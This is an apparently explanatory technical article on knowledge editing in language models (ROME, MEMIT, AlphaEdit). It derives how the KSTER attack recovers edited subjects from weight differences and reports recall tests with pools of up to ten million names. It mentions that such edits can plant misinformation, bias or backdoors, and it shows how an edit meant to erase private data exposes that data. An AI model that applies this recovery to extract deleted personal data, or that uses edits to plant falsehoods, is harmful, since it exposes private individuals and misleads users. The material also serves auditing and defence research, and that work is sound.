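# Reconstructing which facts were inserted from a knowledge-edited model's weight differences

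## How editing methods write facts into weights, and what recovery means

Knowledge editing techniques change what a language model outputs about a chosen fact without retraining the model. They compute a small matrix and add it to some of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For example, an edit can change the model's completion of "The chancellor of Germany is" from "Olaf Scholz" to "Friedrich Merz", ideally while changing little else. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and points out that the tools that correct outdated facts can also plant misinformation, bias or a backdoor. Researchers have also proposed editing as a low-compute way to erase personal data that a model memorised in training.

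The editor computes the added matrix from a formula whose inputs include the facts. Anyone who has the weights from before and after the edit can subtract them to recover this matrix, called the weight difference or ΔW, up to rounding. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called KSTER that works back from ΔW towards the edited facts. How much someone can recover depends on which formula the editor used, how many facts were inserted at once, and what else that person knows.

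### Facts, keys and values

In the editing literature, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Germany, chancellor, Olaf Scholz). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the original object with a target object, here Friedrich Merz. Edits work in only one direction. An edit that teaches a model which city the Space Needle is in does not teach it which landmark is in that city, so changing both takes two edits.

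A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector of numbers, its hidden state, which every layer updates in two steps. First, an attention block mixes in information from earlier tokens. Then a small network, the MLP or feed-forward block, transforms each token's vector separately. The MLP consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them, and the editing methods discussed here change only the second matrix, W. The input to W is the key vector k, and its output, Wk, is the value.

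The terms "key" and "value" come from the linear associative memory, a matrix that maps each of many keys to roughly the right value. We can treat such a matrix as a lookup table, even though no single entry holds a fact. In this view, an MLP takes a vector that encodes a subject and returns a vector that encodes things the model has learned about that subject.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence for this hypothesis about transformers, using a procedure called causal tracing. The researchers ran a model on a factual prompt, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's tokens so that it tended to lose the answer. They then repeated the noisy run, restoring one internal state at a time to its clean value. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an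 average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, MLP outputs had a much larger effect than attention, peaking at 6.6 points compared with 1.6.

The editing methods take the key at the subject's last token, even though an earlier word is sometimes the decisive one. For "Mitsubishi Electric" it was "Mitsubishi", and for "Windows Media Player" it was "Windows". Because the methods always use the last token, anyone trying to recover an edit knows in advance which position to look at.

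To compute the key, the editor feeds the model the subject's name after several short random prefixes and averages the inputs to W at the last token of the name. Defined this way, the key doesn't depend on the wording of the relation, which enters through the value. To compute the value, the editor uses gradient descent to search for a vector v* that makes the model produce the target object in response to the editing prompt when v* replaces the MLP's normal output at that token. A penalty term discourages vectors that change how the model completes "{subject} is a", so that, for example, the model still describes a physicist as a person after the edit. The residual r = v* − Wk is the difference between v* and the matrix's current output for the key.

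### The three update formulas

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method from the same paper, writes one fact into one layer:

ΔW = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here kᵀ is the key written as a row, C⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix C, and the denominator is a single number. Multiplying ΔW by k cancels the fraction and leaves r, so the edited matrix returns Wk + r for this subject, which equals v*.

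Many other matrices would do that too, but using C selects the one that disturbs other facts least. C = K₀K₀ᵀ is the uncentred second-moment matrix of ordinary keys, where the columns of K₀ are keys from everyday text. It shows which directions ordinary keys use heavily. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 hidden states collected by running the model over Wikipedia articles.

As a toy example, suppose keys have only two dimensions, ordinary text uses the first one heavily, and C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edited subject's key is (1, 1). If the editor ignored C, the update would be r times the row (0.5, 0.5), and the output for an ordinary key such as (10, 0) would change by 5r, five times the change intended for the edited subject. With C in the formula, the row becomes roughly (0.01, 0.99). The output for the same ordinary key then changes by only about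 0.1r, while the output for the edited subject still changes by the full r.

ROME handles one fact at a time, and repeating it goes badly. MEMIT is the batch version, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, derived by asking for a matrix that fits the old key-value pairs and the new ones together with the least total squared error. Let K be the key matrix, with one column per edited fact, and R the residual matrix, whose columns are the matching residuals. The solution is

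ΔW = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

C has the same role as before, but it is now multiplied by an explicit weight λ (typically 15,000) that sets how strongly the old associations count against the new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME imposes the new fact as an equality, while MEMIT relaxes it to a least-squares target. MEMIT's outputs for the edited subjects are therefore close to the requested values but not exactly equal to them. In exchange, MEMIT scales to many more edits. Meng and colleagues found that after 10,000 edits to GPT-J (6 billion parameters), the model gave the inserted answer 96.7% of the time with MEMIT and 21.0% with ROME applied one fact after another.

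MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first computes the change in layer 8's hidden state needed for the model to produce the target object. Starting at layer 3, it sets each layer's residual to the remaining gap divided by the number of layers left to edit. The residual is therefore a sixth of the gap at layer 3, a fifth of what remains at layer 4, and all of what remains at layer 8. MEMIT recomputes the activations after changing each layer, so the keys at layer 4 come from a model whose layer 3 has already been edited. Only the shallowest edited layer has the same keys as in the unedited model, and Sun and colleagues analyse that layer's ΔW.

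AlphaEdit starts from the complaint that a weighted compromise still damages old knowledge, and that the damage builds up over repeated edits. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced the compromise with a projection:

ΔW = R Kᵀ P (K Kᵀ P + I)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, and P is a matrix that removes the part of any vector lying along directions that ordinary keys use. The remainder lies in the null space of the preserved knowledge, the directions along which ordinary keys have no component. An update confined to those directions gives zero when multiplied by an ordinary key, so the old outputs don't change. To build P, Fang and colleagues decompose K₀K₀ᵀ into its eigenvectors, discard every eigenvector whose eigenvalue exceeds 0.01, and project onto the rest. They use a cut-off because in practice eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero, which makes the protection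 approximate. It also covers only the knowledge represented in the sample of text.

The formula above is for a first batch. For later batches, the bracket has another term, K_prev K_prevᵀ P, so that new facts do not overwrite recent ones. K_prev holds the keys of earlier edits. After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) on one standard test set, AlphaEdit's edits succeeded in 98.9% of cases and MEMIT's in 65.7%.

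Papers describe the key differently, which matters for recovery, though how much is an empirical question. Fang and colleagues describe it as encoding subject and relation together, whereas ROME and MEMIT compute it from only the subject and random prefixes. In a model that reads left to right, words before the subject can influence the key if the editor includes them, but words after it cannot.

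C and P depend on the model and a sample of ordinary text, not on the edited facts, so an outsider with the pre-edit model can estimate both.

### Rank, row space and singular values

Three notions from linear algebra do most of the work in reading ΔW.

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none of them can be built by scaling and adding the others. ROME's update is a column (r) times a row (kᵀC⁻¹), so every row of the update is a multiple of that one row. The update therefore has rank one, which is why the method is called Rank-One Model Editing. An update that writes N facts in one batch has rank at most N, however large the matrix is.

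The row space of a matrix is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding its rows. It describes which inputs the matrix responds to, because any input at right angles to the whole row space produces zero output. The column space is defined the same way for columns and is the set of possible outputs. For the key matrix K, the column space is the set of all linear combinations of the edited facts' keys, which we call the key space.

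Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks any matrix M into a sum of rank-one pieces,

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

with the pieces in order of size. Each σ is a positive number, the singular value, which gives the strength of its piece. The u vectors are at right angles to one another and span the column space; the v vectors are likewise at right angles and span the row space. For recovery the useful part is that the SVD needs only the matrix itself. Someone who has ΔW can count its pieces and find its row space without knowing any of the facts that went into it. The individual v vectors, however, are not the individual facts. With several edits in the batch, each v is in general a mixture.

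### Who would read an edit back

Someone seeking deleted data has the most obvious motive to reconstruct an edit. Suppose a model has memorised Alice's phone number, and the developer edits it away and publishes the new weights. The number is still in the old weights, but finding it among billions of parameters without knowing what to look for is hopeless. The difference between the old and new weights narrows the search to whatever the developer thought worth removing. Sun and colleagues treat this as the central threat, since an edit meant to protect private data helps an attacker find it.

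An auditor or regulator wants the same information for the opposite reason. A developer might announce that an update corrects some outdated facts, and the auditor wants to check that it changes nothing else. Ordinary users who have downloaded an open-weights model are in a similar position when its publisher releases a patched version.

A data thief, a defender and an auditor need different parts of the fact. The thief mainly needs the subject and relation, which identify whom to ask about and what to ask. The thief can then get the original object by putting that question to the unedited model, as Sun and colleagues do, rather than from the weight difference. The target object may be useless to the thief, because it is just whatever the developer chose to put in place of the secret. Someone defending against a malicious edit most needs the target object. Youssef and colleagues try to recover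 it first because it is the output an attacker wants to steer the model towards, and knowing it sharply limits the search for the rest of the fact. An auditor would want the subject, relation and target object, though a list of subjects alone would expose an edit that the developer never announced.

A defender also wants to undo the change. Anyone with both sets of weights can do this trivially by restoring the old matrix, so it is difficult only for someone who never had that matrix.

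### Three levels of access

Weight access, which the sources call "white-box", means having both sets of weights and therefore ΔW. In Sun and colleagues' version, the attacker also knows the editing algorithm and its settings, has the covariance matrix C, and has a candidate pool, which is a list of possible subjects and prompt templates guaranteed to contain the right ones. They relax the assumption about C in some of their tests. The candidate pool helps the attacker more, because the attacker only has to pick from a list. Success at this is weaker evidence than producing a name without a list would be.

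Output access ("gray-box") means seeing only the two models' output probabilities for prompts one chooses. A customer might have this access through an online service that shows these probabilities before and after an update. Anyone with weight access also has output access, since they can run both models.

At the third level, the defender has only the edited model's weights, like someone who downloads a model from a stranger and suspects tampering. Youssef and colleagues work in this setting. They have the edited matrix and all the weights that the edit left untouched, but neither the original matrix nor any information about the edit. Unlike a customer with only output access, the defender can inspect the model's internals, but cannot compute ΔW without the original matrix.

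### The test sets

CounterFact is one of two collections of facts that supply most of the edits in this research. Meng and colleagues built it for the ROME paper, and each of its 21,919 records specifies a false fact to insert. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, using the editing prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". The record also includes paraphrases, which test whether the edit carries over to other wordings, and prompts about the headquarters of other Turkish institutions, for which the model's answers should not change.

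The other collection, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), is a question-answering set, and its edits insert true facts. One sample record pairs the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" with the answer 1958.

The difference affects what there is to recover. GPT-J already answers about 26% of the zsRE questions in Meng and colleagues' test correctly, so for those records the original and target objects are the same, and the edit may change very little. On CounterFact, GPT-2 XL assigns a higher probability to the false object than to the true one in 22% of cases before any editing. The original object, meaning the model's answer before the edit, can therefore differ from the answer that the data set lists as correct.

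The parts of a fact also differ in how hard they are to guess. CounterFact has 20,391 distinct subjects, 749 objects and 34 relations. A random guess would get the relation right about once in 34 tries and the subject about once in 20,000, so a recovery rate means little without the number of candidates.

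## What the update formulas reveal, and what they hide

Two matrices in MEMIT's update formula depend on the edited facts. The key matrix K encodes the subjects, and the residual matrix R encodes the requested changes in output. Someone with weight access sees only their combined effect, ΔW = R Kᵀ(C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹. Sun and colleagues note that K is hard to recover directly because R is unknown too. Similarly, knowing that two numbers multiply to 36 isn't enough to identify them. A second problem is that K also appears inside the inverse, which makes the formula awkward to read. Some algebra removes the second problem and much of the first.

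### Rewriting the MEMIT update

The algebra relies on the Woodbury identity, a standard formula for the inverse of a matrix after the addition of a low-rank term. For an invertible matrix A and matrices U and V of matching sizes,

(A + UV)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹U(I + VA⁻¹U)⁻¹VA⁻¹

In MEMIT's case A is C, U is K and V is Kᵀ. C has to be invertible, and it is if ordinary keys use every direction at least a little (the technical condition is that C is positive definite). Let G stand for KᵀC⁻¹K, a square matrix with one row and one column per edited fact. Substituting into MEMIT's formula gives

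ΔW = R[KᵀC⁻¹ − G(I + G)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹]

Both terms in the bracket end in KᵀC⁻¹. Taking that out leaves I − G(I + G)⁻¹, which equals (I + G)⁻¹. The result is

ΔW = R(I + G)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹

The claim amounts to (I + G)Kᵀ = KᵀC⁻¹(C + K Kᵀ), which holds because both sides multiply out to Kᵀ + KᵀC⁻¹K Kᵀ.

The new form is easier to interpret. When the update acts on an input, C⁻¹ first shrinks the directions that are common in ordinary text. Kᵀ then compares the result with each edited key to give one number per fact. (I + G)⁻¹ adjusts those numbers for overlap between the keys, and R turns them into a change in output.

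C⁻¹ now stands alone at the right-hand end, so anyone who has C can cancel it:

ΔWC = R(I + G)⁻¹Kᵀ

Each row of ΔWC is a linear combination of the edited keys, which are the rows of Kᵀ. The row space of ΔWC therefore lies inside the key space, and equals it if the columns of R are linearly independent. R is still unknown, but this no longer matters, because R affects only which combinations of keys appear in the rows.

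ROME is the simplest case. Multiplying its rank-one update by C makes every row a multiple of the edited key k, so an outsider can recover k exactly, except for its length and sign. For a single fact, MEMIT's update is ROME's multiplied by g/(1 + g), where g = kᵀC⁻¹k.

The correction doesn't depend on the overall scale of C, because multiplying C by a positive constant doesn't change the row space of ΔWC. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) writes C as λE[kkᵀ], the average of kkᵀ over ordinary keys times the weight λ. An outsider who wants only the key space therefore doesn't need the correct value of λ, though λ does matter on the output side.

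### A case small enough to do by hand

Suppose keys have three dimensions and C is diagonal with entries 1, 4 and 1, so ordinary text uses the second dimension most. An editor changes one fact with key k = (1, 1, 0). Every row of ΔW is then a multiple of kᵀC⁻¹ = (1, 0.25, 0).

An outsider who skipped the correction would compare candidates with that row. The projection score ρ is the length of the part of a candidate's key that lies inside the recovered space, divided by the key's full length. With only one recovered direction, ρ is the absolute cosine of the angle between the key and that direction. The edited key scores 1.25/(1.031 × 1.414) = 0.857. An unedited subject with the key (1, 0, 0) scores 1/1.031 = 0.970, so it ranks above the edited one. This happens because the editor's formula shrank the second dimension to protect ordinary text, which also tilted the row away from the edited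 key.

Multiplying by C turns the row back into (1, 1, 0). The edited key now scores 1 and the unedited one 0.707.

Adding a second edited fact with the key (0, 0, 1) turns the key space into a plane. A third candidate, the unedited key (1, 1, 1), lies in this plane because it is the sum of the two edited keys.

| Candidate key | One edit, row of ΔW | One edit, after multiplying by C | Two edits, after multiplying by C |
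|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0), edited in both cases | 0.857 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1), edited in the second case | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0), never edited | 0.970 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| (1, 1, 1), never edited | 0.700 | 0.816 | 1 |

With two edits, three candidates have a perfect score, and nothing in the scores can tell the outsider which one to drop.

### From the key space to a list of subjects

The attack by Sun and colleagues applies these steps to the shallowest edited layer. It takes the rank of ΔW as the number of edited facts, N. It computes the singular value decomposition of ΔWC and keeps the first N right singular vectors, V_N, as a description of the key space. It then puts each name in the candidate pool into a generic template, "The mother tongue of {} is {}", and runs the unedited model to get the key at the name's last token. Finally, it scores every candidate by ρ and returns the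 N candidates with the highest scores.

Three theorems cover this procedure for MEMIT. Theorem G.12 shows that the column space of V_N equals the column space of K, assuming that C is positive definite and that K and R both have full column rank. Full column rank means that no edited key is a linear combination of the other edited keys, and likewise for the residuals. In the proof, rearranging the singular value decomposition expresses V_N as K times an N × N matrix. That matrix has rank N, so it is invertible, and multiplying K by an invertible matrix does not change its column space.

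Full column rank also lets an outsider infer N from the rank of ΔW. Sun and colleagues argue that this condition is mild because keys have thousands of dimensions, so one is very unlikely to lie exactly in the span of the others unless N approaches the dimension of the keys or the outputs. Two edits about the same subject are a plausible exception. If the editor computes keys from only the subject and random prefixes, changing both a person's employer and their birthplace gives K two identical columns. Together, the two edits then add only one to the rank, so an outsider would still find the subject but would undercount the edits.

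The theorem also assumes that ΔW is exact. Rounding in published weights adds a small error to every entry, which usually gives the matrix full rank in the strict sense. In practice, an analyst has to count only the singular values that are clearly larger than the rounding noise.

Theorem G.13 concerns identifying the edited subjects. It adds the assumptions that the candidate pool contains every edited subject and that the keys are separable under the generic template. Separable means that, for some angle δθ greater than zero, every unedited candidate's key makes an angle with the key space that is at least δθ larger than that of any edited candidate's key. With these added assumptions, the attack returns exactly the N edited subjects, and a gap of at least δθ separates the last correct candidate from the first wrong one.

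This second theorem is weaker than it looks. Since ρ is the cosine of the angle between a candidate's key and the key space, separability already means that edited subjects outrank unedited ones. The algebra does show that the outsider can find the right key space. Whether real names separate in that space has to be tested experimentally.

There is some reason to expect that edited subjects' keys can be separated from unedited ones. If the outsider used the editor's own template, each edited subject's key would lie exactly in the key space, and they would be separable as long as no unedited subject's key did too. A different template moves the keys. Sun and colleagues looked at how far, using ten well-known people and ten templates about topics such as religion, employer and place of death. In Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), more than half of the attention went to the subject's own tokens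 whatever the template, and each person's activations at the shallowest edited layer were highly similar across templates. The sample was small and included only famous people, and separability also requires different subjects to have clearly different keys.

High dimension helps keep the scores of unedited names low. A key in GPT-J has 16,384 dimensions, so a vector pointing in a random direction would score about √(N/16,384) after N edits, or 0.08 for 100 edits. Unedited names should score higher than this because real keys share the directions that ordinary text uses heavily. The gap between edited and unedited names also shrinks as N grows, and it disappears if the edited keys span the whole space.

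### When C is only an estimate

An outsider who estimates C from a different sample of text has a slightly wrong matrix, C′ = C + ΔC. Multiplying ΔW by C′ recovers the span of C′C⁻¹K, a tilted version of the key space. Theorem G.16 limits the damage. If C′ is still positive definite and

‖ΔC‖ < sin(δθ/2) / ‖C⁻¹V_N‖

then the attack still returns exactly the right N subjects. The double bars denote the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The argument is geometric. The tilt between the true and recovered spaces is at most arcsin(‖ΔC‖ ‖C⁻¹V_N‖), and no candidate's angle to the space can change by more than the tilt. In the worst case an edited subject moves away by that amount while an unedited one moves closer by the same amount, so the guaranteed gap shrinks from δθ to δθ minus twice the tilt.

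In the toy case with one edit and two candidates, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), the gap δθ is 45 degrees and the bound on ‖ΔC‖ is 0.525. Skipping the correction amounts to using the identity matrix as C′, which gives an error of 3. This is far outside the bound, and the wrong candidate ranks first. Estimating the middle entry as 3.5 instead of 4 gives an error of 0.5, just inside the bound. The theorem then guarantees a gap of only about 2 degrees, although the actual gap is about 37 degrees.

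Keeping the error within the bound is sufficient for the attack to work, but far from necessary. An estimate of 3 for the middle entry is outside the bound, yet the edited key still scores 0.99 against 0.80. Using 2C instead of C exceeds the bound by a wide margin but doesn't change the recovered space. So the theorem shows that small errors don't defeat the attack, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate of how large an error would. Sun and colleagues add that sampling error typically falls with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as much text roughly halves it.

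### Why a batch hides its individual keys

In the toy table, (1, 1, 1) scored the same as the two edited keys. Different sets of edits can produce exactly the same ΔW, so a better score wouldn't break the tie.

Take any invertible N × N matrix A and replace the key matrix K with KA. Its columns are new vectors in the same key space. Now replace R with

R′ = R(I + G)⁻¹(Aᵀ)⁻¹(I + AᵀGA)

Putting KA and R′ into the rewritten MEMIT formula returns the original ΔW, because the factors containing A cancel. Every basis of the key space therefore fits the observed weight difference equally well, given suitable residuals. Sun and colleagues use a more general form of this substitution in a theorem about their defence.

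In the toy case, let r₁ and r₂ be the residuals for the keys (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Using the keys (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) instead, with residuals 0.778r₁ + 0.75r₂ and 0.778r₁ − 0.75r₂, would have produced the same matrix.

The singular vectors are also mixtures, and their order depends on the residuals as well as the keys, so even the strongest one doesn't necessarily correspond to a single subject.

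A candidate pool of actual names lets an outsider discard nearly all the alternatives that fit the matrix, because almost no vector in the key space is the key of an actual name. An unedited name could still match falsely if its key is close to a combination of edited keys. Even then, the match is not entirely spurious, because the edit also changes the model's output for that name. In the toy case, the update shifts the output for (1, 1, 1) by 0.556r₁ + 0.5r₂, although nobody meant to edit that subject.

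People trying to undo some edits and keep others face a related difficulty. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, work with the edited matrix rather than ΔW. They expect a single singular component to contain information about several facts, so deleting whole components would remove edits that the user wants to keep. Their method therefore learns a separate weight, or gate, for each entry of the leading singular vectors, and shrinks the entries that matter for the chosen facts. Training the gates requires the subject and relation of each fact to be reversed. As with the candidate pool, the method identifies individual edits using information from outside the matrix.

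In principle, the residuals could also help identify the original keys. The residual for one real edit should push the model towards one target object, whereas the blended residuals in the alternative explanation would push it towards two. Someone might use this difference to choose between bases without a list of names, but they would have to translate the residuals into words, which is a separate problem.

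### What AlphaEdit leaves out

The same identity works for AlphaEdit, with P in the place of C⁻¹:

ΔW = R(I + KᵀPK)⁻¹KᵀP

There is no covariance matrix to cancel, so the outsider can take the singular value decomposition of ΔW directly. The row space of ΔW is the span of the columns of PK, the edited keys after P has removed their components along ordinary directions. But P, unlike C⁻¹, has no inverse, so the outsider can't recover those components by multiplying PK by another matrix.

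Sun and colleagues state in Lemma G.18 that adding any matrix ΔK with PΔK = 0 to K leaves AlphaEdit's first update unchanged. This follows almost immediately, because the formula contains K only through PK. The component (I − P)K, the part of the keys along ordinary directions, therefore doesn't affect ΔW and can't be recovered from it, even if P and R are known.

The attack on AlphaEdit therefore applies P to every candidate's key before it measures ρ. Without this step, an unedited key can outscore the edited one. Suppose that P removes the first of three dimensions and the edited key is (1, 1, 0), so the row space of ΔW is the direction (0, 1, 0). Without projection, the edited key scores only 0.707, because half of its squared length lies in the removed dimension, while an unedited key (0, 1, 0.5) scores 0.894. After projection, the edited key becomes (0, 1, 0) and scores 1, while the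 unedited key still scores 0.894.

Two subjects whose keys differ only in the removed part look the same after projection. An unedited key (5, 1, 0) also becomes (0, 1, 0) and ties with the edited one. The guarantee for AlphaEdit therefore assumes that subjects remain separable after projection, that PK has full column rank, and that the pool contains the edited subjects. Under these assumptions, Sun and colleagues prove counterparts of the MEMIT results, showing that the outsider recovers the span of PK (Theorem G.20) and then the exact list of subjects (Theorem G.21).

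The loss may not hinder an outsider much. P presumably discards directions that many subjects share, so what remains could be the more distinctive part of each key. An outsider who also has the unedited model can, once a candidate's name matches, run the model on that name to approximate the whole key, including the part that P removed.

### The output side

The columns of ΔW carry information about the residuals and, unlike the rows, need no correction. In ΔW = R(I + G)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹, the product to the right of R has full row rank under the same assumptions as before, so ΔW and R have the same column space. An outsider who knows nothing about the subjects can therefore find the span of all the output changes that the editor requested.

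Recovering target objects from that span is harder than recovering names from the key space. To test a name, the outsider needs only the name and the unedited model. Testing a target object the same way would require its residual, which the editor computed by optimising a vector for a particular subject, prompt and target. Sun and colleagues call this circular because computing R requires the information the attack is trying to extract.

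Part of the circle opens once the subjects are known. Multiplying ΔW by the key matrix gives

ΔWK = R(I + G)⁻¹G

Column i of the result is the difference between the edited and unedited matrices' outputs for subject i. With one fact, it is r scaled by g/(1 + g). With more facts, each column can also contain some of the other facts' residuals. The two keys in the earlier toy case don't overlap after weighting by C⁻¹, so G is diagonal and the columns are 0.556r₁ and 0.5r₂. If the second edited key were (1, 0, 1) instead, the first subject's output would shift by 0.478r₁ + 0.174r₂, with about a quarter of the total weight coming from the second fact's residual.

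The mixing is reversible if the outsider has all the keys and the correctly scaled C. They can compute G, and then

R = ΔWK(I + G⁻¹)

For the pair of keys just described, 2.333 times the first subject's shift minus 0.667 times the second's gives r₁. The same formula holds for AlphaEdit with KᵀPK in place of G, so it works even though AlphaEdit hides a component of the keys.

In practice the outsider approximates the keys with a generic template, and G⁻¹ magnifies small errors when two keys are nearly parallel. If two edits concern the same subject and have identical keys, G has no inverse. The outsider can then recover only a multiple of r₁ + r₂, and can't determine from ΔW how much each edit contributed.

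The scale of C matters because G shrinks as λ grows. Averaged over ordinary keys, kᵀE[kkᵀ]⁻¹k equals the number of dimensions, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. With Meng and colleagues' λ of 15,000, this gives a g of about 1.09, and a lone edit with such a key would get about 52% of its requested residual from the layer. This calculation assumes an average key. The key of a rare name may well have a larger g, in which case the edit would get more.

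A recovered residual would still need interpretation. In GPT-J, Meng and colleagues optimise the change wanted at the last edited layer for 25 steps and keep its length below three quarters of the original hidden state's. The shallowest layer's share is a sixth of that change, so it is at most an eighth of the hidden state's length. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) says that the residuals for one fact differ between layers only in size, not direction. But *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* notes that MEMIT recomputes the remaining change after each layer's update, which could change its direction. Under both accounts, the residual at the shallowest layer points in the direction of the whole desired change. An outsider who recovers it there should therefore read it as a change to the hidden state several layers later.

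The obvious tool for reading it is the logit lens, which multiplies an internal vector by the model's unembedding matrix. The model normally uses this matrix to convert its final hidden state into a score for each token. If the target object's first token had one of the highest scores, the outsider would have the new answer without knowing the relation. That would be useful because a key computed from the subject alone contains no information about which relation the editor changed. Someone who already knew the subject and relation could just ask the edited model.

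No published study seems to decode ΔWK, or the unmixed residuals, into target objects, so this part of the inversion is derived but untested. Some related results suggest that a test would be worthwhile. *Backward Lens* (2024) applied the logit lens to the gradients that ordinary training computes when it teaches a model a new answer. Over 100 edits, each with a single backward pass, the target token ranked among the least probable at most layers. Training subtracts the gradient, so a very low rank means that the update adds the target's direction to the output. In later layers, the ranks also suggested that the update subtracts the direction of the model's original answer.

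Those gradients come directly from a loss on the target token. A MEMIT residual comes from many optimisation steps and acts through all the layers above it, so it need not resemble the target's direction in the vocabulary. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) comes closer in that it applied the logit lens to models edited with ROME and MEMIT, but it examined the activations that pass through the MLP and attention matrices rather than the difference between the old and new weights. The closest tested method for target objects is by Youssef and colleagues, who train a layer of the model to produce the target object from the whole edited matrix after a single edit.

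A direct test would need little beyond what Sun and colleagues' experiments already produce. It would compute keys for the subjects the attack identifies, unmix the residuals, and count how often the logit lens ranks the target object's first token first. Running the test with both the editor's exact keys and the generic-template approximations would show how much of any failure comes from errors in the keys.

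## Tests of finding the edited subjects in a list of candidates

The theorems do not establish whether the keys of real names separate well enough for an outsider to pick out the edited ones. Sun and colleagues tested this with the first stage of KSTER. This stage recovers the key space from ΔW, ranks every name in the candidate pool by its projection score ρ, and returns the top N, where N is the estimated number of edits.

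This stage involves no training. The key at the shallowest edited layer doesn't depend on any layer above it, so testing a name takes one pass of a short sentence through the first few layers. This makes very long lists practical to test.

### Why a generic template is enough

The editor and the outsider compute their keys from different sentences. In Sun and colleagues' formal set-up, the columns of K are keys computed from the editing prompts. For example, the editor might use "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", while the outsider tests the name with "The mother tongue of Gazi University is", which makes no sense for a university. The attack works only if the key depends almost entirely on the name rather than the sentence around it, which Sun and colleagues call subject invariance.

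Their direct evidence is the small experiment on Llama 3 with ten famous people. Its templates made the test fairly demanding, because only the words before a name can influence its key, and these templates had long, varied openings, such as "At the end of their life journey, the recorded place of death of".

The finding that over 50% of the attention fell on the subject's tokens is the weaker evidence, because attention weights don't measure how much the other tokens changed the key. The similarity of each person's keys across templates is a more direct measurement, but it doesn't show whether two different universities' keys are far enough apart. The recall tests check both similarity and separation, because an edited subject has to outrank other names even though its key comes from the wrong sentence.

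### Recall with 2,000 candidates

Sun and colleagues edited GPT-J, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In each run they sampled N facts from the first 2,000 records of CounterFact or zsRE, and the candidates were the subjects of those 2,000 records. They inserted one fact at a time with ROME and up to 100 at once with MEMIT and AlphaEdit. They averaged every result over five runs.

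With 100 edits, recall at N was as follows:

| Model | MEMIT, CounterFact | MEMIT, zsRE | AlphaEdit, CounterFact | AlphaEdit, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A random list of 100 names from this pool would contain about 5% of the edited subjects. Each cell in the table summarises 500 edits, though the five samples come from the same 2,000 records and so probably overlap a little. AlphaEdit's projection evidently doesn't hinder the outsider here, since recall for AlphaEdit is equal to MEMIT's or a point higher in every column pair, even though part of each key is missing from ΔW.

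The attack returns N names, where N is its estimate of how many subjects the editor changed. If N is correct, the list contains one wrong name for every subject the attack missed, so a recall of 0.94 means that six names in a list of 100 are wrong. This matters little to someone hunting for deleted data, because checking six extra names takes only a few queries. But an auditor who wants to accuse a developer of secretly editing a particular subject would need some further check on each name.

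For ROME, recall was 1.00 for all three models on both data sets. This result is based on the least data, although it looks like the best in the paper. Each cell contains five edits, one from each of five runs. If the true success rate were only 55%, all five would still succeed about one time in twenty. Treating all 30 edits as independent raises that 55% to about 90%, but the runs on different models may have used the same facts.

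The attack on ROME clearly works, since a random guess would be right once in 2,000 tries. This success is also expected in theory, because with a single fact the outsider recovers the key's direction exactly and no other edits are mixed with it. It is still unclear how often the attack fails, because 30 edits are too few to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 5%. The test is also easy, since a baseline that compares only the two models' outputs found all five subjects in five of the six cells.

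### Ten million names

A real attacker would rarely have a pool as small as 2,000 names. Sun and colleagues therefore enlarged their pool in steps to 10 million with names from IMDb, the film and television database, and repeated the attack on 100 MEMIT edits.

| Model and data set | 2,000 names | 100,000 names | 10 million names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CounterFact | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
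| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, CounterFact | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, zsRE | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, zsRE | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The largest drop was three percentage points, with a pool 5,000 times as large. (GPT-J's starting value on CounterFact is a point higher than in the main results.) About one in a thousand random lists of 100 names from the largest pool would contain an edited subject. This is the strongest result for the subject stage, and it answers much of the concern that the attacker only has to pick from a short list, because an attacker who can use every name in a large public database doesn't need to know much in advance.

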